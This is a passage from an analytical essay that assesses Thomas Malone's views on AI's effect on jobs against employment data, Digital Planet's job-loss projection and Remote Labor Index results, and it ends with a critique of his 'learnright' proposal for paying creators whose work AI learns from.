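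Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have avoided this problem by classifying what users ask their chatbots to do. Their studies also found that people mostly use the chatbots for information work. Cai and colleagues mention that one of these studies found users giving the chatbot larger and more complex tasks over time, with less guidance, a change that a count of products can't show.

The map also doesn't show whether an AI application automates an activity or helps a person do it. Cai and colleagues list this among their method's limitations and plan to add the distinction. In their instructions to GPT-5.1, a car that steers and brakes by itself but needs a human ready to take over belongs under "Drive car". A car with nobody in it would presumably go there too, although only the driverless car could replace a taxi driver. The project's website, MIT's *AI and the Future of Work*, lists predicting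 which jobs AI will automate and which it will augment as part of the work, along with forecasting displacement.

Even with that distinction, predicting what will happen to jobs would take data that the tree doesn't have yet. A job is made up of activities, and its future depends on how many hours each one takes, whether the rest of the job still needs a person, and whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper.

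### Information workers and health care

Malone has nevertheless drawn conclusions about jobs. In The Boston Globe in April 2026, Hiawatha Bray paraphrased Malone as saying that health care jobs are relatively safe, because some industries demand empathy, a sense of ethics and a knack for teamwork. Bray's summary of the MIT findings, quoted by MIT News, was that AI "mainly threatens workers who manage information", though not all of them.

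The claim about information workers is well supported as a description of where AI applies. A different MIT team reached a similar result by starting from what leading AI models can do instead of from products on sale. According to MIT CTL's *AI's impact on jobs?* (2026), marketing, software development, accounting and law have high exposure on that team's map. Exposure alone does not show whether jobs are at risk. Creating information is the largest kind of information work on Malone's map, and in his group's meta-analysis people and AI worked together better on creation tasks than on decisions. Heavy use of AI to create information could mean fewer workers or better-equipped ones.

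The health care claim has less support. In its favour, the team found no software applications under "Administer (treat)", "Collaborate" or "Confer". They suggest that such activities may need the human abilities in the EPOCH framework (empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope). But the same lack of applications under "Create information" would count as a possible business opportunity, and a category can also be empty because of how applications were classified. A therapy chatbot, for example, might well be classified under "Converse", leaving "Administer (treat)" empty.

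EPOCH is also weak support. Isabella Loaiza, one of its two creators, told MIT Sloan, "We wanted to show how AI is going to complement workers", which is a hope to test rather than a finding. Creativity is one of the five abilities in EPOCH, yet most of the software applications in Malone's data create information of some kind. Machines also perform social activities. Robots that teach, keep people company or interact with clients make up almost 3% of the 2024 total, or roughly 600,000 machines.

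A good deal of AI money already goes into health care. Medical robots account for 29% of the robot market by value, the largest share of any segment. Household floor cleaners make up most robots by number but not by value, although *Is AI coming for your job?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces parts of the Globe article, quotes a passage saying that most of the money spent on robots goes to them. Surgeons generally control surgical robots themselves, so the spending on medical robots doesn't suggest that surgeons are about to lose their jobs. It does show that a field's need for empathy and ethics doesn't keep AI out.

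Malone's method suggests asking about particular activities rather than "health care jobs," a category he would want to break up. Hospitals employ people to bill insurers, code records and schedule appointments, which is information work like any other. Nurses do charting, much of which AI can do, but they also lift, wash and dress patients, which today's robots mostly can't. In the same blog post, Malone attributes robots' small share of AI spending to hands that can't match human dexterity. This lack of dexterity is probably a better explanation than empathy for why nurses and care workers are safe for now, but a less lasting one. Dressing patients is the first use the team lists for a future robot.

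People may prefer a human nurse even when a machine could do the work. In the Altoona Mirror's *Experts say AI can't do it all yet* (2026), an expert named Iansiti recalls valuing a nurse's human connection when he was ill in hospital, and says he wouldn't have let a robot take the nurse's place. He expects AI to take on paperwork and free nurses to spend more time with patients. A hospital could also use the saved hours to hire fewer nurses, and its choice will depend more on budgets and staffing rules than on which activities AI can perform.

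## How fast Malone expects jobs to change, and what he wants done

Malone thinks employers will take longer than many people expect to start using AI for the activities it can do. In April 2026 he told The Guardian that "many people are overestimating the rate at which jobs will change", a remark also quoted on MIT Sloan's page about him. He said there was a long history of people overestimating both the impact of new technology and the speed of its adoption, and gave the dotcom era and self-driving cars as examples.

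He also doubted some of the explanations that companies give for layoffs. A company in financial trouble looks better if it blames AI for the cuts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has similarly accused some firms of "AI-washing", according to *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a report from Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University. Investors can also reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. When the financial technology firm Block announced layoffs of about 40% of its workforce in an AI-driven restructuring, its share price rose about 20%. Block's explanation may have been true, but other managers have a reason to copy it, so layoff announcements are a poor measure of how many jobs AI is taking.

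### Signing "We Must Act Now"

Malone signed a short statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers released on 13 July 2026. The organisers announced it in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Ethier's *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn* (2026) lists him among four signatories from MIT Sloan, and the school's own page also names him.

The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The risks they name include "large-scale job displacement" (Forbes, 2026), and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (quoted in Stone Center, *We Must Act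 Now*, 2026).

The statement is compatible with what Malone told The Guardian in April, because it is about what could happen, while his remark was about how fast jobs will probably change. Someone who puts the chance of rapid mass displacement at one in ten can consistently think that most forecasts are too fast and that governments should prepare anyway, because one in ten is a high risk for something so damaging. Both could also be right if the transformation took 25 years. That would be much faster than the Industrial Revolution, which took generations, but slower than many forecasts. Malone didn't give a rate of his own in the remark, so it's hard to say which forecasts he thinks are wrong.

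Daron Acemoglu took a similar pair of positions. He signed the statement, and twelve days later The Guardian quoted him in an article headlined "The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn't coming anytime soon", as MIT's Stone Center (2026) noted. Acemoglu said, in comments quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, that he had helped revise the text and agreed most with its ending, which is about AI that complements humans. That ending is close to what Malone has argued since *Superminds*, which may be why Malone signed, though this is a guess.

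His signature on the joint statement is harder to reconcile with his calm advice about jobs in 2018, although even then he wanted support for displaced workers. The statement contains no specific policies, so signing it doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The employment data so far mostly support Malone's caution about how fast jobs will change. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab studied how the mix of US occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk, but they found broad stability. In its analysis of 14 October 2026, the lab still found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain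 Unclear*.

But the occupational mix is a coarse measure. If firms stop hiring junior programmers and keep senior ones, the share of programmers in the workforce will fall only slowly, even though new graduates will be affected immediately.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed of five groups of occupations, sorted by exposure to AI. They find no evidence of widespread displacement. Erik Brynjolfsson also helped organise "We Must Act Now", so he evidently sees no conflict between that finding and the call to prepare.

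Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

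Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing jobs. Malone's point about what companies say about layoffs therefore doesn't help explain it, because a company that never advertises a junior post has nothing to announce.

The pace at which the gap has grown gives some support to Malone's expectations. The gap was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after the starting point, and grew by about four points in the next eleven months. That is slightly slower than its earlier average, even though AI was improving quickly. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mainly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits Malone's view that the way people and AI combine matters, although the measure of automation comes only from conversations with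 Anthropic's Claude.

It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and UK "beginning in 2022", which is early for generative AI to be the whole cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

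That now looks a little too cautious, at least about whether young people face a problem. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study found little adjustment in base pay within exposed occupations, but that measure can miss this kind of loss because it excludes graduates who end up in other work, such as a shop job.

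### The projection of 9.3 million lost jobs

Digital Planet projects much larger losses. In its median scenario, AI puts 9.3 million US jobs at risk over the next two to five years, about 6% of the 151 million it analysed. The range is 2.7 to 19.5 million. The expected loss is 57% for writers and authors and 55% for computer programmers. If these figures are right, Malone's caution is badly misplaced.

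But the model contains almost no information about speed. Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* explains how the team estimated automation from records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. These records show which activities people automate more than others, but not how much of the total work AI does. The team therefore assumed that the most vulnerable tasks were already 25% automated and scaled the others to match. It also assumed that automation of every task follows the same S-shaped curve, and moved each task five units along it. In terms of odds (the automated share divided by the rest), this means:

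future odds = current odds × e⁵, or about 148 times the current odds

A task that starts at 1% automated has odds of 1 to 99. Those odds become about 1.5 to 1, so the task ends up 60% automated. A task that starts at 10% ends at 94%, and one that starts at 25% ends at 98%.

The team then calculated how much work would remain in each occupation and how much expertise that work would require. It estimated job losses from those changes using a relationship that David Autor and Neil Thompson had estimated from employment in recent decades. It then reduced the estimated losses for jobs that require physical activity, in some cases to zero.

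The team chose both the 25% and the five units, and it acknowledges that it has no fixed way of converting the units into years, so the "two to five years" doesn't come from the calculation. Someone could accept every other step and date the same losses to 2040. Digital Planet also deliberately left out jobs that AI creates, which makes its projection the kind of count that Malone thinks gets too much attention. The projection is useful for comparing occupations and places, but it is hardly evidence that Malone is wrong about the rate of change.

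Digital Planet's findings challenge Malone's hopes for augmentation. It found that the occupations AI helps most often have the highest projected job losses, because more productive staff can do the same work with fewer new hires. That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The measures of AI assistance and projected losses both draw on Claude usage, so occupations that use Claude a lot will tend to score highly on both. The payroll data, which record actual employment, show no such decline where AI use is mainly complementary.

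### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The best reason to expect faster change is how quickly AI agents have improved at completing whole projects. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

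The index tests AI working alone, so it is relevant to whether AI could replace workers. It doesn't measure employment, and a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that clients will give AI 41.3% of their projects. Clients would still have to identify which results fall in the other 58.7%, and checking may require the same kind of professional the AI was meant to replace. Freelance projects also have a brief and a finished product, while many salaried jobs consist largely of working out what the brief should be.

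Even so, these results limit how much anyone can infer from stable employment. The ADP data end in June 2026, and for most of the period they cover, AI agents could do hardly any of these projects. Stable employment up to then shows that the models of 2023 to 2025 did not cause mass displacement. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a model that can do two projects in five, especially as firms take time to reorganise around a new tool.

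### Is past overshooting good evidence?

Malone's two examples support him to different degrees. Investors in the dotcom era were wrong about timing and about particular companies, but online commerce did become huge, and Malone had predicted much of it in 1987. So the episode is a reason to expect delays, but not a small final effect on jobs.

Self-driving cars are a closer parallel, because the technology itself took longer than promised. However, a car has to handle rare and dangerous situations immediately, and its mistakes can kill people. In much office work, somebody can correct an error the next morning. Generative AI also needs no new fleet of vehicles, which helps explain why it spread so quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which adoption among US workers approached 50%.

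A better example for Malone would be the telephone switchboard. Semafor reports that 340,000 people in the US still connected calls by hand in the 1950s. These jobs took at least six decades to disappear after the automatic switch was invented, which is good evidence that employers can be slow to adopt technology that can already do their workers' jobs. But employers can stop hiring newcomers to an occupation long before its last member retires, and this may already be happening to the young workers in the ADP data.

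The weakness of all such examples is that people remember them because the forecasts overshot. A fair test would also include forecasts that now look too cautious, such as Malone's own prediction, three years before ChatGPT, that human-level AI was probably many decades away. He has a decent historical argument that adoption will be slower than enthusiasts expect, but a poor one that AI's abilities will also improve more slowly than they expect.

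Judging by the record up to mid-2026, Malone is probably right that many people overestimated how fast jobs would change. Digital Planet quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in May 2025 that within five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Nothing close to that has happened. But his prediction runs until 2030, and the Remote Labor Index results are a good reason not to assume that the next four years will resemble the first.

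### Learnright

Malone's most specific policy proposal is about paying the people whose work AI learns from. Three days after the July statement appeared, Malone and Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, called for a new right that would let creators decide whether AI systems may learn from their work (*Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*, 2026). Malone had first proposed the idea in 2023, according to Eastwood's *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training*. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) sets out the legal argument.

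Copyright law has long stopped people from copying a work without permission, but it lets anyone learn from it. Malone and Pasquale argue that this arrangement depended on the limits of human learning, because no person could memorise thousands of artists' works and produce variations on them instantly. AI companies say that training is "fair use", which US law permits without payment, and dozens of copyright owners have sued over it. Learnright would settle the question by adding a seventh exclusive right to the six that copyright holders have.

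In practice, a novelist who wanted protection would register a book. AI companies would then need a licence to train on it, which they would negotiate with the novelist or, more likely, with an agent who represents many writers. A clearinghouse could also handle the licensing, much as the non-profit ASCAP collects royalties from radio stations for songwriters and publishers. Supply and demand would set the price. Auditors would check each company's training data, employees who reported unlicensed use would earn rewards, and penalties would have to cost more than licences. Auditing only the inputs avoids the much harder task of tracing a sentence in a chatbot's answer back to a particular book.

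Malone's main argument is that if AI can instantly paraphrase or imitate a work, fewer people will buy the original, so creators will have less reason to make new work. AI companies will then have less new material to learn from. Malone and Pasquale concede that licensing "would cost AI companies in the short term", but expect the companies to gain in the end. The companies still need a law to make them pay, probably because each benefits from new books and articles no matter who pays for them, and so would rather have its competitors pay.

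The payments might be too small to matter. A single novel adds very little to a model trained on millions of works, so the market price of learning from it could be tiny. To take invented round numbers, if AI companies paid $1 billion a year for 10 million registered works, the average work would earn $100 a year, which is little incentive to write another book. Collective bargaining could raise the price, but the novelist would still have to compete with the licensed model for readers.

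Malone and Pasquale respond directly to the objection that collective licensing would be too cumbersome. They reply that workable payment schemes have emerged for other new technologies. They also expect opt-in registration to help, because it would keep out the vast amount of material that nobody thinks is worth protecting. Malone and his co-authors argue against allowing free access for the sake of better AI, saying it would eventually reduce the supply of new work.

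A more serious objection is that licensing could protect the largest AI companies from competition. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that these companies can afford expensive licences and newcomers can't. Malone and Pasquale say that small startups would pay proportionally less. That is only a partial answer, because even a small startup needs a great deal of material to build a general-purpose model. S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026) reported a warning from Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, that a different copyright proposal in the Senate might exempt existing models and so lock in "an oligopoly that would control all future AI". A learnright law that exempted models already trained on free material would create the same problem.

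Learnright is a narrow response to lost jobs. It would give some income to authors, artists and publishers, and require AI companies to pay for the human writing that Malone says ChatGPT could not have existed without. But employers usually own the copyright in what their staff produce, so the licence fee for code used to train a model might go to a company that no longer needs the programmers who wrote it. A 22-year-old who can't find a first job would also gain little, because they have little work to license.
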